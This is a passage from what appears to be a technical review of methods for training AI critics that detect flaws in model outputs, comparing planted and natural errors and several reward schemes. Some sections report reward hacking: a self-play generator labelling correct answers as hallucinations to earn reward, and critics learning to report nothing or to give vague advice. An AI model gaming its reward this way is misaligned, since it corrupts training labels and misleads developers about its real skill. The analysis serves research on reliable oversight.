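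Natural errors, unlike random ones, depend on their context. A model tends to make an error where the wrong result looks plausible to it, so it is also likely to miss that error when checking. This explanation applies most strongly to models that check work like their own, since a critic that reads another model's answers may miss different errors. The models were also very small and trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment is a reason for caution about planted flaws more than a measure of how badly a large critic would do.

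A third result shows a much smaller loss. *World Models in Words* (2026) describes a model that learned to prefer valid reasoning about physical scenes to versions with planted errors. It chose correctly in 79% of comparisons when the planted errors were of kinds not seen in training, and in 71% when the errors were natural. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the skill transferred. The task was easier than annotation, however, because the model only had to choose between two texts, not say what was wrong with either. The paper explains the gap by saying that planted errors "can be too clean".

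Experts, like ordinary annotators, often disagree about natural flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of flawed solutions, some with planted flaws and some with natural ones. In one of the natural sets, lawyers, medical doctors and experts in the constructed language Lojban reviewed model-written arguments sentence by sentence. Of the 2,786 sentences that at least one reviewer criticised, 890 (32%) did not count as flawed because too few other reviewers agreed. In surgery, the share was 44%. In another natural set, two clinicians reviewed GPT-4's answers to difficult medical questions, and neither reached the official answer on 97 of the 319 questions.

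Because Recchia and colleagues were planting the flaws, they could require them to be clear. They asked experts to write wrong solutions to graduate-level science questions, each with an unambiguous first error subtle enough to deceive a non-expert with internet access. Critiques are much easier to grade against such labels, but a critic trained only on them never sees the borderline cases that make up much of what reviewers argue about. The collection can't show how well skill at finding planted or natural flaws transfers from one to the other, because the two kinds come from different subjects and Recchia and colleagues tested existing models rather than training critics.

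### Letting models plant the flaws

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models, rather than people, could plant the flaws. This would be much cheaper, and the flaws might look more like a model's ordinary errors. In practice, models need close supervision to do it well. When Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 draft the wrong solutions to the science questions, experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports that a model told simply to plant bugs soon produced little more than superficial one-line changes. One remedy in that work was to reuse the model's own failed repairs as new bugs, which are closer to natural errors.

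Rewarding the planter for difficulty can make its flaws less realistic. Choi and colleagues trained one model both to plant bugs and to fix them, rewarding it for planting bugs that it could fix on some attempts but not all. The bugs became harder but less realistic, and the model's success on human-written bugs rose at first and then fell. Unit tests can confirm that code is broken but can't check whether a bug is one a person would write.

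To correct the drift, the researchers collected 900 reference bugs from people and models. They gave the planter a bonus for bugs that resembled these, and sometimes gave the fixer a reference bug in place of a planted one. The average fix rate rose from 29.1% to 36.1%, and even 50 reference bugs brought some improvement.

Using reference bugs of all origins raised the fix rate on gpt-oss-20b's natural errors from 12.6% to 21.3%, but using only human-planted bugs lowered it slightly, to 11.0%, even though the model got better at fixing human-planted bugs. A developer who wants a critic for a model's natural errors should therefore collect at least some of those errors, even if most of the training data is artificial.

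In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a critic that looks for hallucinations. A generator model reads a question and its source documents and writes a plausible but wrong answer. The critic then examines this answer ten times. The generator's reward is the share of attempts in which the critic misses the hallucination, so if the critic finds it in two of the ten attempts, the reward is 0.8. But if the critic misses it every time, the reward is 0. This exception discourages flaws that are impossible to detect, which may not be flaws at all.

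The generator could still exploit the reward by writing a correct answer and labelling it as hallucinated, which earned a reward when the critic mostly failed to object. Yang, Liang and colleagues therefore gave the reward only if the known correct answer was missing from the text or the text named a person, place or other entity that the sources did not mention. They also penalised evasive answers. Without the check for real hallucinations, all 500 test outputs earned a reward, but none of the ten that the researchers inspected contained a hallucination. With the full set of checks, nine of the ten inspected did, and only 91 of the 500 outputs earned a reward. Ten examples are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large. An unchecked generator can fill the training data with false labels, which planting is supposed to prevent.

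The researchers tested the critic on RAGTruth, whose flaws occurred naturally. They started from a 7-billion-parameter critic already trained on RAGTruth's human labels, which scored an F1 of 70.1 at deciding whether a response contains any hallucination. Three rounds of self-play raised this to 72.9, then 73.8, then 74.3. The gain came from recall, which rose from 63.1% to 72.4%, while precision fell from 79.6% to 77.2%. A version that answered without written reasoning started higher, at 78.9, and one round of self-play raised it to 80.5. So planted flaws can improve a critic's performance on natural ones, though both versions had first learned from natural flaws.

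The generator also has to keep adapting, because flaws from a fixed generator may help the critic for a while and then harm it. The researchers compared fixed and adapting generators on a different set of benchmarks, using a smaller critic and the same amount of training. With the fixed generator, the critic's average F1 rose from 82.5 to 83.3 in the first round and then fell to 73.6 in the second. With the adapting generator, it reached 84.4.

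The critic in this system outputs a list of spans, but its self-play reward depends only on whether its yes-or-no verdict is correct, because the small generator couldn't reliably identify where its own hallucinations were. This gives up one of the main advantages of planting, which is that people who plant a flaw know where it is and what is wrong. The self-play labels indicate only that a flaw probably exists, so the experiment doesn't show that model-planted flaws can teach a critic to locate or explain errors.

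### Training on natural flaws instead

Yang, Zhu and colleagues made the closest comparison of natural and planted flaws as training data in their work on table-reading errors. They trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter critic to judge whether a response misquotes or omits values from a table. They trained the first on responses that Qwen3-8B wrote without being told to make errors, with labels from a larger model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. They trained the second on errors planted by a rule-based program, which replaced a value with one from another row or column, deleted a table row that the response relied on, or removed an item from a list in the response.

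Training on natural errors raised the critic's average F1 from 69.5 to 78.2 on natural errors from three models and three datasets. It improved on every combination of model and dataset, even though all its training examples came from one model and one dataset. The critic trained on planted errors improved when either the model or the dataset matched its training, but it did worse than the untrained critic on financial tables and on responses from Llama4-Scout. Yang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of the planted errors.

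The filter on planted errors may have contributed. The researchers kept an error only if it changed the final answer when Qwen3-8B tried the question again. This ensured that the planted errors mattered but excluded the many table-reading errors that don't affect the final answer.

The comparison also favours the first critic because Sonnet 3.7 supplied both that critic's training labels and the test labels, although it saw the correct answers only when labelling the test. A critic that had learned Sonnet's labelling tendencies would score well even where Sonnet was wrong. This may make the gap between the two critics look larger than it is, but it can't easily explain why the second critic scored below the untrained model.

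The first critic also improved the answering model's responses. When it rejected a passage, the model tried again, up to eight times. On the main dataset, this raised the accuracy of Distill-Qwen-7B from 49% to 54% and reduced the share of its responses with a table-reading error from 46% to 31%. But the critic gave only true-or-false verdicts, so these results are evidence about detecting natural errors, not explaining them.

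*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic without planted flaws or stored labels. For each answer, the critic names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a false date in a biography or an input that will make a program fail. An outside validator checks the claim, using Wikipedia for biographies and running a test for code. If the critic is right, it earns 1 and the answering model earns 0. If it is wrong, the rewards are reversed. Both models learn from pairs of successful and unsuccessful outputs, so the critic always trains on natural errors from the current answering model.

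In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks. On code, the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct rose from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on a fixed set of tests raised it to 55.9. The improvement is small, but the method used 2,000 problems, while the alternative used about 22,000.

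As with planted hallucinations, the critic had to keep learning. In the code experiment, 42.3% of the test cases proposed by a frozen critic exposed a real error at first, but this fell to 33.9% as the answering model learned to avoid the errors the critic tested for. The rate stayed above 39% when the critic continued to train. With biographies, the answering model wrote fewer correct facts when the critic was frozen, 17.8 per biography against 21.6 with the adapting critic. A slightly higher share of its facts were correct, 82.5% against 81.7%, because it wrote less.

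Even for the adapting critic, about 60% of the facts it challenged by the end of training on biographies were correct. That is acceptable during training, because the validator catches the false alarms, but a human reader would have to check each one. The critic also has to name a fault in every answer, and the method doesn't teach it when to report none. If an answer is flawless, every claim of a fault fails, so there is no successful claim to pair with the failed ones.

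It also needs a reliable validator. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the validator's decisions with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. A date can be checked against Wikipedia, and a test suite can show whether a program crashes. Weak arguments and misleading summaries usually have no such check, and a person who planted the flaw may be the only one who knows for certain what it is.

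## Rewarding overlap with the spans that people marked

If people have already marked the flaws in a set of answers, a program can reward the critic by comparing its spans with the marked ones. Training then needs no raters, reward model or outside validator. The comparison takes almost no compute, and a critic can't raise its score by writing more persuasively. This method suits flaws that occupy a definite piece of text, such as a date in a summary that the source doesn't support.

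### Counting shared characters

Let *P* be the set of character positions that the critic quotes and *G* the set that people marked. For these two sets, F1 simplifies to the span F1:

F1 = 2 · |*P* ∩ *G*| / (|*P*| + |*G*|)

where the bars count characters. On a clean response, as before, an empty list earns 1 and any quotation earns 0.

Suppose a summary mentions six people where the source mentions five, and annotators marked the word "six". A critic's reward is 1 if it quotes "six", 0.46 if it quotes "six people", and about 0.10 if it quotes the whole 60-character sentence, even though all three annotations point to the same mistake. Dong and colleagues note that when a flaw is only a few words long, moving a boundary by one token can cut the F1 from 1.0 to 0.2, which makes training unstable. Some of these penalties are arbitrary, since annotators often disagree about exact boundaries.

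Long flaws can carry far more weight than short ones. If a response contains an invented 90-character sentence and a wrong three-digit number, a critic that finds only the sentence scores 0.98, and one that finds only the number scores 0.06. The number may be the more dangerous error, but finding it barely raises the critic's reward.

### Why the critic drifts towards reporting nothing

Su and colleagues used this reward to train RL4HS, a critic that writes out its reasoning and then lists the unsupported passages. They first checked whether a model without this training produced any good attempts for reinforcement learning to build on. Written reasoning did not help Qwen2.5-7B on a single attempt. When they sampled many attempts and kept the best, the results were much better with reasoning than without it, so the model could already find many of the flaws, though not reliably.

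Training with GRPO improved the critic, but its recall gradually fell as training went on while its precision stayed high. The cause is the way GRPO turns rewards into advantages. Take one clean response and one flawed response, and suppose that the critic writes eight critiques of each, four of them empty:

| Response | Critiques | Rewards | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Four empty | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +1 |
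| Clean | Four non-empty | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1 |
| Flawed | Four empty | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| Flawed | Four non-empty | 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 | +0.5 |

For the flawed response, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the four non-empty critiques have advantages of +2.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Over both responses, the average advantage is +0.25 for empty critiques and −0.25 for non-empty ones. A critic that can't tell the two responses apart therefore learns to report less on both, rather than to report only on the flawed one. Su and colleagues measured this bias in the untrained model and found that its empty critiques had a higher average advantage than its non-empty ones on all three kinds of task in RAGTruth.

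The imbalance arises because the reward separates empty critiques from non-empty ones perfectly on a clean response but less cleanly on a flawed one. Finding the right passage in a flawed response is hard, so the non-empty critiques earn widely varying rewards. This spread enlarges the group's standard deviation, and because GRPO divides by it, the gap between empty and non-empty critiques shrinks. The imbalance doesn't come from 1 being a bigger reward than 0.6, since if all four non-empty critiques had earned 0.6, their advantages would have been +1 and those of the empty critiques −1, and the two responses would have balanced.

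For the same reason, lowering the reward for a correct empty list doesn't work. If it earned 0.5 instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation for the clean response would both halve, and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Su and colleagues therefore halve the advantages of clean responses after dividing by the standard deviation, a method they call class-aware policy optimization (CAPO). In the example, the clean response now contributes +0.5 and −0.5, which exactly offsets the flawed one.

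The balance is exact because of the numbers chosen for this example. As a critic improves, its non-empty critiques of flawed responses become more consistent and the gap for those responses widens, so a fixed factor of one half could eventually favour reporting too much. Su and colleagues chose the factor by testing on held-out data. They had already given flawed responses extra weight to even out the two classes, so CAPO in effect gives flawed responses twice the weight of clean ones.

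They also tried removing the division by the standard deviation, using a variant called Dr. GRPO, in which a smaller reward for clean responses does have an effect:

| Reward for a correct empty list | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 45.8 |
| 0.5 | 54.7 | 62.2 | 49.4 |
| 0.1 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 52.3 |

Recall rises as the reward shrinks, as the explanation predicts. Su and colleagues conclude that rescaling the reward cannot solve the problem and describe the variant as inferior to standard GRPO. But standard GRPO scored 54.2, slightly below the variant with a reward of 0.5. CAPO scored higher than both, at 55.9, though the differences are small.

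### What CAPO adds

Dong and colleagues trained their own critics with GRPO and CAPO, which allows a second test of the remedy. These are the results on the RAGTruth test set:

| Experiment | Training | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, 7B | Fine-tuning | 50.1 | 54.1 | 47.0 |
| | GRPO | 54.2 | 64.9 | 47.3 |
| | CAPO | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |
| Dong and colleagues, 4B | Fine-tuning | 58.7 | 57.5 | 59.9 |
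| | GRPO | 60.2 | 66.4 | 55.1 |
| | CAPO | 60.4 | 62.2 | 58.7 |
| | SOPO | 63.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 |

The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable because Su and colleagues averaged the scores of three tasks, Dong and colleagues pooled all the text, and the base models differ. When Dong and colleagues recalculated the 7-billion-parameter CAPO critic's score by their own method, it rose from 55.9 to 56.9.

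Within each half, GRPO's gain over fine-tuning came almost entirely from precision. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, recall fell by nearly five points, the drift that Su and colleagues described. CAPO recovered about four points of recall in both experiments but lost precision. Overall, F1 rose by 1.7 points in the experiment by Su and colleagues and by 0.2 in the one by Dong and colleagues. Over ten test runs each, the trained critics averaged 59.75 with CAPO and 59.49 with GRPO.

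CAPO therefore seems to change which errors the critic makes more than how many it makes. This can still help a developer who cares more about missed flaws than about false alarms. Even in the original experiment, the gain depended on the task. F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4 on descriptions of businesses, most of which contain a flaw, but fell from 51.2 to 50.9 on news summaries, most of which don't.

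Dong and colleagues also object that CAPO scales the advantages after GRPO has made them average zero within each group, which keeps the updates stable. Scaling can shift the average away from zero only if the factor differs between critiques in the same group. In CAPO the factor depends only on whether the response is clean, and all the critiques in a group concern the same response. Multiplying all their advantages by one half, for example, leaves the average at zero. Dong and colleagues observed instability when they scaled advantages by the length of a dialogue, which varies within a group, so their result isn't evidence against CAPO.

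The evidence supports the overlap reward even without CAPO. A small critic trained this way beat much larger general models in both experiments, and some of the skill carried over to new material. When Su and colleagues trained the critic on two of the three RAGTruth tasks and tested it on the third, it did better on each unseen task than general reasoning models, whose F1 was often below 40. But the advantage over fine-tuning may shrink as models get larger, since it was 5.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.9 for the 14-billion one.

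### Hints from a teacher

CAPO does nothing for a flaw that the critic misses in all eight attempts, since every advantage is then zero. Dong and colleagues address these groups with SOPO, short for Socratic guided policy optimization. During training, a second language model acts as a teacher and gives hints:

1. The critic writes its reasoning and a list of spans, and a program computes the span F1.
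2. If the F1 is above 0.6, the exchange ends.
3. Otherwise, the teacher gives a hint with a probability of 60%.
4. The critic tries again after a hint, for up to six attempts in total.

The teacher sees the correct spans but must not reveal them. It identifies the first wrong step in the critic's reasoning, briefly explains why that step doesn't fit the source, and asks a leading question. The 0.6 threshold leaves some room for errors in the human labels, because the critic doesn't have to reproduce them exactly.

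The reward is the average F1 over all attempts, reduced by 20% for each attempt after the first. Suppose the critic scores 0, receives a hint, and then scores 0.8. The average is 0.4, which the reduction lowers to 0.32. If the other seven exchanges in the group all score 0, the critic can learn from this one because its reward is higher. The averaging discourages the critic from failing on purpose to get a hint, and the reduction favours critics that need no help.

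The training objective gives a whole exchange a single advantage, so when a hint leads the critic from a bad first attempt to a good one, training reinforces both. Dong and colleagues leave finer credit assignment to future work. Still, the critic works without a teacher at test time, and from early in training its first attempts were better than those of the GRPO and CAPO critics.

Over ten test runs, SOPO averaged 63.34, which is 3.6 points above CAPO (95% interval 1.5 to 5.8). The interval covers variation between test runs and test examples but not between training runs, because Dong and colleagues trained each critic only once. SOPO's gain over GRPO depended heavily on the base model. It was 3.1 points for the main 4-billion-parameter model, 1.9 for a smaller one, and only 0.4 for an older 8-billion-parameter model.

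The form of the hint made a difference:

| Hint | F1 |
|---|---|
| Analysis and a question | 63.3 |
| Question only | 62.3 |
| Analysis and a question, with facts from the answer revealed | 61.7 |
| Short instruction, such as to check the numbers again | 60.8 |
| Analysis only | 59.5 |

Analysis alone did no better than plain GRPO. Revealing facts from the answer produced almost the same reward by the end of training but a lower test score, which suggests that the critic had partly learned to rely on the training examples' answers. The teacher didn't have to be powerful; one with 4 billion parameters still led to an F1 of 62.2, perhaps because it already had the answer and only had to explain it.

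Copying a strong teacher's reasoning was not enough either. Dong and colleagues gave the 80-billion-parameter teacher the correct spans for 10,000 training examples, had it write out reasoning for each, and fine-tuned the critic on the results. The critic's F1 averaged 50.1, below that of the fine-tuned model that all these critics started from. Hints seem to help because they address the critic's own mistakes.

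The gains varied across flaws. For very short flaws with a subtle error of logic, F1 rose from 0.31 with GRPO to 0.56 with SOPO. For the very shortest flaws, mostly wrong numbers and dates, the full hints added little. On responses with exactly one flaw, F1 rose only from 0.559 to 0.584, because the critic still tended to flag parts of the text that had no flaw. Such responses become more common as language models improve.

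### Partial credit for a near miss

Span F1 gives a critic no credit for quoting the sentence next to the flawed one, even if the two are closely connected. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that falls gradually with distance from the marked error. Its critic reads a mathematical solution divided into numbered steps and names the first wrong step, or reports that every step is correct. Experts labelled the first error in more than 40,000 solutions.

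If the critic misjudges whether the solution contains an error, it earns −1. Otherwise it earns

*R* = λ^*d*

where *d* is the number of steps between its answer and the true first error, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the critic earns 1 for the exact step, 0.5 for an adjacent step and 0.25 for one two steps away. If it correctly reports that a solution has no errors, it earns 1.

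The penalty of −1 also reduces the drift towards silence. If the four empty critiques of the flawed response in the earlier example earned −1 instead of 0, they would average −0.96 after division by the standard deviation, and the non-empty ones would average +0.96. This would nearly balance the clean response without CAPO. Lowering the reward for silence therefore works on flawed responses but not on clean ones, because on flawed responses it widens the gap between empty and non-empty critiques relative to the spread within each group.

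However, the two non-empty critiques that found nothing real would now have positive advantages of 0.64, so training would make them more probable. The OPV reward has a similar problem. A critic that names the wrong step in a flawed solution always gets a higher reward than one that reports no error, so it can increase its reward by learning which solutions are flawed without learning where they go wrong.

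The results are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it. On a benchmark that Wu, Kong and colleagues built, their critic correctly judged whether a solution contained an error 83.1% of the time without seeing reference answers, up from 69.4% for the model they started from. When the critic also had to identify the exact step, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 71.9%. It therefore improved more at detecting errors than at locating them. However, its training also included fine-tuning on successful critiques, and no experiment isolates the effect of the reward.

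Distance works as a measure here because a mathematical solution has an order, and a single early mistake can undermine everything after it. An ordinary answer can have several unrelated flaws. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluScope*, handle these by matching spans one to one. Their critic annotates errors in answers to questions about images and assigns each error to one of 12 types. A program pairs each reported span with at most one true span and measures the overlap of each pair, which is the text they share divided by the text that either covers. It then multiplies the average overlap per true flaw by

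exp(−(*n* − *m*)² / *m*)

where *n* is the number of reported flaws and *m* the number of true ones. This detection score makes up 70% of the reward. The other 30% is a similar overlap score that counts only the pairs with the right type.

Each flaw counts equally, regardless of its length. If an answer has two flaws, a critic that marks one exactly and reports nothing else gets a detection score of 0.30, while a critic that marks both exactly but adds a false alarm gets 0.61. Rewarding the critic for identifying the type of each flaw also seems to help it locate errors. When Jin and colleagues removed that part of the reward, the average detection F1 on an outside benchmark fell from 64.0 to 61.3.

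The formula divides by *m*, so it is undefined for a response with no flaws. The training data mostly avoids this case because Gemini-3-Pro marked the errors in wrong answers and inserted errors into correct ones. The critic therefore learned to match another model's marks rather than people's. Training only on flawed answers doesn't push the critic towards marking nothing, but it also doesn't reward the critic for recognising that an answer has no flaws.

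### A softer score

Lyu and colleagues measured the all-or-nothing behaviour of F1 on human annotations of translations. Where people had marked no errors, the researchers added up to six imaginary errors, one at a time. F1 fell to 0 with the first and couldn't fall any further, so only 17% of the additions lowered it. Their alternative, SoftF1, fell with every addition.

SoftF1 gives each character a severity of 1 for a major error, 0.5 for a minor error and 0 for no error. Let *L* be the number of characters in the text, *C* the total severity that the critic assigns and *H* the total that people assigned. Let *D* be the sum of the differences between the two, character by character. Then

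soft precision = 1 − *D* / (*L* + *C*)

soft recall = 1 − *D* / (*L* + *H*)

and SoftF1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A critic that flags five characters of a clean 100-character translation now scores about 0.95 instead of 0, and one that flags half the text scores much less. In a group where all eight critiques of a clean response contain false alarms, SoftF1 would provide the contrast that F1 lacks.

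The same softness is a serious problem on flawed responses. Consider a 100-character text whose only flaw is a major error five characters long, and a critic that labels everything it reports as major:

| Critique | F1 | SoftF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the error exactly | 1 | 1 |
| Marks the error and five sound characters | 0.67 | 0.953 |
| Reports nothing | 0 | 0.951 |
| Marks only five sound characters | 0 | 0.905 |

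A critic that misses the only error scores about 0.95, almost the same as one that finds the error but marks a few characters too many. In a text of 1,000 characters, a critic that marks nothing would score about 0.995.

The high score for an empty critique is harmful because it now ranks above a wrong critique. Its level alone wouldn't matter, since GRPO ignores the overall level of the rewards. Suppose a group contains four empty critiques, one copy of each of the two critiques that find the error, and two that mark only sound text. With F1 as the reward, the non-empty critiques have an average advantage of +0.56 and the empty ones −0.56. With SoftF1, the non-empty critiques average −0.18 and the empty ones +0.18. The critic would then learn to report less on flawed responses as well as on clean ones, and CAPO couldn't correct this because it changes only the weight of clean responses.

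Lyu and colleagues used SoftF1 to compare a model's critiques with one another. They had the model write up to 256 critiques of a translation and kept the one most similar, on average, to the others. They then trained the model to prefer these critiques to the least similar ones. The trained model had an average SoftF1 of 0.938 and an ordinary F1 of 0.538, compared with 0.922 and 0.475 for the original model's single best guess.

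The method benefited from starting with a model that reported too many errors. Llama-3.3-70B's most probable critiques flagged about 37,600 errors, compared with 24,500 marked by people. Choosing critiques by SoftF1 reduced the model's total to 33,200. A push to report fewer errors helps such a model but harms one that already misses most flaws.

Ordinary F1 can also favour critics that report few errors. In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues used xCOMET, an evaluation model that attaches a confidence to each error it reports. When they discarded every error reported with less than full confidence, F1 rose from 0.302 to 0.560 and SoftF1 from 0.889 to 0.928. But xCOMET's agreement with human rankings of translation systems fell from 0.757 to 0.657. The discarded reports apparently contained useful information about quality even though they matched the human spans poorly.

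### The explanation earns nothing

None of these rewards depends on why the critic thinks a passage is wrong. In the file-opening function from the beginning, a critic could quote the line with `startswith` and wrongly claim that Python has no such method. If people had marked that line, the critic would still earn full reward.

In an example from Su and colleagues, an article about a restaurant mentions "catering services", which don't appear in the data about the business. The untrained model missed the error, while RL4HS quoted exactly those two words. In its reasoning, RL4HS notes that the claim seems inconsistent with the data, but then speculates about a typographical error or a misinterpretation and never says plainly that the data doesn't list catering. It would have earned the same reward with a clear explanation or with none. The example therefore supports only the conclusion that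 the critic located the error, although Su and colleagues call the reasoning it learned "genuine, faithful, and semantically grounded".

Training sometimes ignores available information that is needed to grade explanations. The experts who labelled solutions for Wu, Kong and colleagues also wrote down what was wrong with each flawed step. But the reward and the filter that selected critiques for fine-tuning both use only the step number, so a critique that identifies the right step but gives a mistaken reason could earn the reward and pass the filter.

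Jin and colleagues tested their critic's explanations by giving them to the model that had written the answers. After four rounds of feedback, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 68.8% to 77.6% when the feedback marked only the flawed passages, to 79.4% when it also named the type of error, and to 81.2% when it included the critic's explanations. The explanations contained suggested corrections, so the last gain may come more from the corrections than from an accurate account of the error. They used this test only to evaluate the finished critic, not to compute its reward.

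## Rewarding critiques that lead to better answers

People usually want a critique so that they can fix something, and the fix is often easier to check than the critique. For example, a developer can run a program's tests or compare the solution to a mathematics problem with the known answer. The developer can therefore give the critique to a model, have it revise the answer, and reward the critic if the revision is better, without anyone having to mark flaws. Unlike the overlap reward, this reward also depends on the critic's explanation, because the model has to act on it.

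### From critique to reward

In an early version, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, trained a small critic with PPO to help GPT-3, a fixed model more than 200 times its size, revise summaries and plans, and rewarded it when the wording of the revision came closer to a reference answer. Later systems follow the same steps:

1. A model answers a question.
2. The critic reads the question and the answer and writes a critique.
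3. A reviser, usually the model that wrote the answer, reads the critique and writes a new answer.
4. A program or a judge model evaluates the new answer, and the result becomes the critic's reward.

For the file-opening function described earlier, a test might check that the function refuses a request for a file in `/safedir_old`. If the critic explains why `startswith` lets the request through, and the revised function refuses it, the critic earns a reward of 1. The developer needs the tests only for training, after which the critic works from the question and answer alone.

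### Code that passes its tests

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this reward to programming in a method called CTRL. The critic started as the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder, and an unmodified copy of that model writes and revises the code. The critic analyses the program, suggests improvements and gives a verdict. GRPO trains it with a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

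Few of the untrained model's critiques led to a correct revision, so the researchers began with fine-tuning. They ran each program, gave the model hints based on the test results, and trained it to write the resulting critiques without the hints. These are the results on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, as shares of all problems:

| Critique | Solved | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
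|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| From the untrained model | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| The same critic, five rounds | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.9% |

Fine-tuning led to more repairs but almost as many new errors. Reinforcement learning then helped more by preventing new errors (2.2 points) than by adding repairs (1.2 points). The untrained model could match the trained critic's 11.8% only when it was given the test results.

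The critic also raised the success rate of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.6% to 23.0% on the same problems. But on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained model (35.4%) than with those from the trained critic (33.4%).

A critic can earn this reward without identifying a specific flaw. Advice to start again with a different algorithm earns a reward of 1 if the new program works, and the hints used in fine-tuning included this advice for programs that failed completely. After training, the revised programs resembled the originals less than they did when the model criticised itself. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the critic is willing to recommend major changes when necessary. Such advice may help the reviser, but a person who wants to know which line is wrong learns little from it.

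### Comparing several revisions with the original

Many answers have no tests. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RCO, a method that instead uses a judge model to decide whether revisions are better than the original. The method was applied to dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. For each critique, the reviser writes five revisions, and the judge compares each one with the original twice, swapping the order to cancel any bias towards the first or second position. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the critique's utility is the average. If the revisions win six of the ten comparisons and tie two, the utility is 0.7.

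Training moves the critic towards a target distribution:

p*(c) ∝ p(c) · exp(U(c) / β)

where *p*(*c*) is the starting critic's probability of writing critique *c*, *U*(*c*) is the critique's utility, and β controls how far the critic may move. With β = 0.2, for example, a critique with a utility of 0.9 becomes about 7.4 times more likely, relative to one with a utility of 0.5, than it was before.

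With GPT-4 as the judge, critiques from a Llama-3-8B critic trained with RCO had an average utility of 84%, compared with 76% before training. A critic trained on a judge's direct preferences between critiques reached 73%. People preferred revisions based on the RCO critic's critiques to those based on the other critic's by 47.5% to 27%, with the rest tied. They also preferred the RCO critiques themselves, but by a smaller margin of 38% to 29.5%. On question answering, they preferred the other critic's critiques but the revisions based on the RCO critic's. This human comparison used only 40 answers per task, so the details are uncertain, but it suggests that the critiques people like are not always the ones that help a model most.

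### Why the critic also needs a reward for its verdict

A critic must first decide whether an answer needs fixing. Xi and colleagues found that rewarding successful revisions doesn't teach this well. They tried three rewards on grade-school mathematics problems:

- **Final correctness:** 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- **Change in correctness:** 1 for a repair, −1 for a new error and 0 for no change.
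- **Correction:** 1 for a repair, 0.2 if a correct answer stays correct, and 0 if the revision is wrong.

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious. Its critiques preserved correct answers but led to few fixes of wrong ones. With the correction reward, its critiques led to more fixes but kept making correct answers wrong. With each reward, the critic got better at judging either correct or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

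Xi and colleagues suggest that this happens because all three rewards depend only on the reviser's answers. A simple example shows how. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are correct, and that the reviser leaves an answer alone if the critic approves it. If the critic objects, the reviser fixes 25% of wrong answers and breaks 20% of correct ones. A critic that can't tell them apart has two simple strategies:

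| Strategy | Correct after revision | Total final-correctness reward | Total correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| Object to everything | 58 | 58 | 19.6 |

The final-correctness reward favours approving every answer, while the correction reward favours objecting to every answer. The change-in-correctness reward totals 0 for approving everything and −2 for objecting to everything, so it favours approval by the same margin as the final-correctness reward. The critic would get more reward by learning which answers are wrong, but until it can, it scores higher by approving everything or objecting to everything, depending on the reward.

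The solution in Critique-RL is to train in two stages. In Stage I, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is right, and the reviser plays no part. In Stage II, it also earns a reward when the revised answer is correct. The verdict reward continues, and a penalty discourages the critic from drifting away from its Stage I behaviour. These are the results with a 3-billion-parameter critic and a reviser of the same size, on two sets of mathematics problems:

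| Training | MATH: correct answers | MATH: correct verdicts | AQuA: correct answers | AQuA: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – | 50.0% | – |
| CTRL (revision reward only) | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.5% | 62.2% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| Stage II only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Stage I only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Both stages, but no verdict reward or penalty in Stage II | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |

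Skipping Stage I lowers the score on MATH by only one point, probably because Stage II rewards verdicts too. The verdict reward therefore seems to matter more than having a separate stage for it. On AQuA, when Stage II rewarded only revisions, verdict accuracy fell from 68.2% to 61.6%, which eliminated the benefit of Stage I. Final answers improve much less than verdicts, however. On MATH, the full method beat CTRL by 13.5 points on verdicts and 2.5 on answers.

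A critic can also judge answers correctly but explain their flaws unhelpfully. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, fine-tuned a critic that judged answers to competition problems correctly 80.6% of the time, but its critiques raised the reviser's success rate only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often located an error but gave only vague advice. They therefore trained it first on verdicts and then on verdicts and revisions together. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) also adds the success of several revisions to the verdict reward, to make that reward less noisy. The combination made a 7-billion-parameter model better at both writing critiques and solving problems.

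### When the reviser deserves the credit

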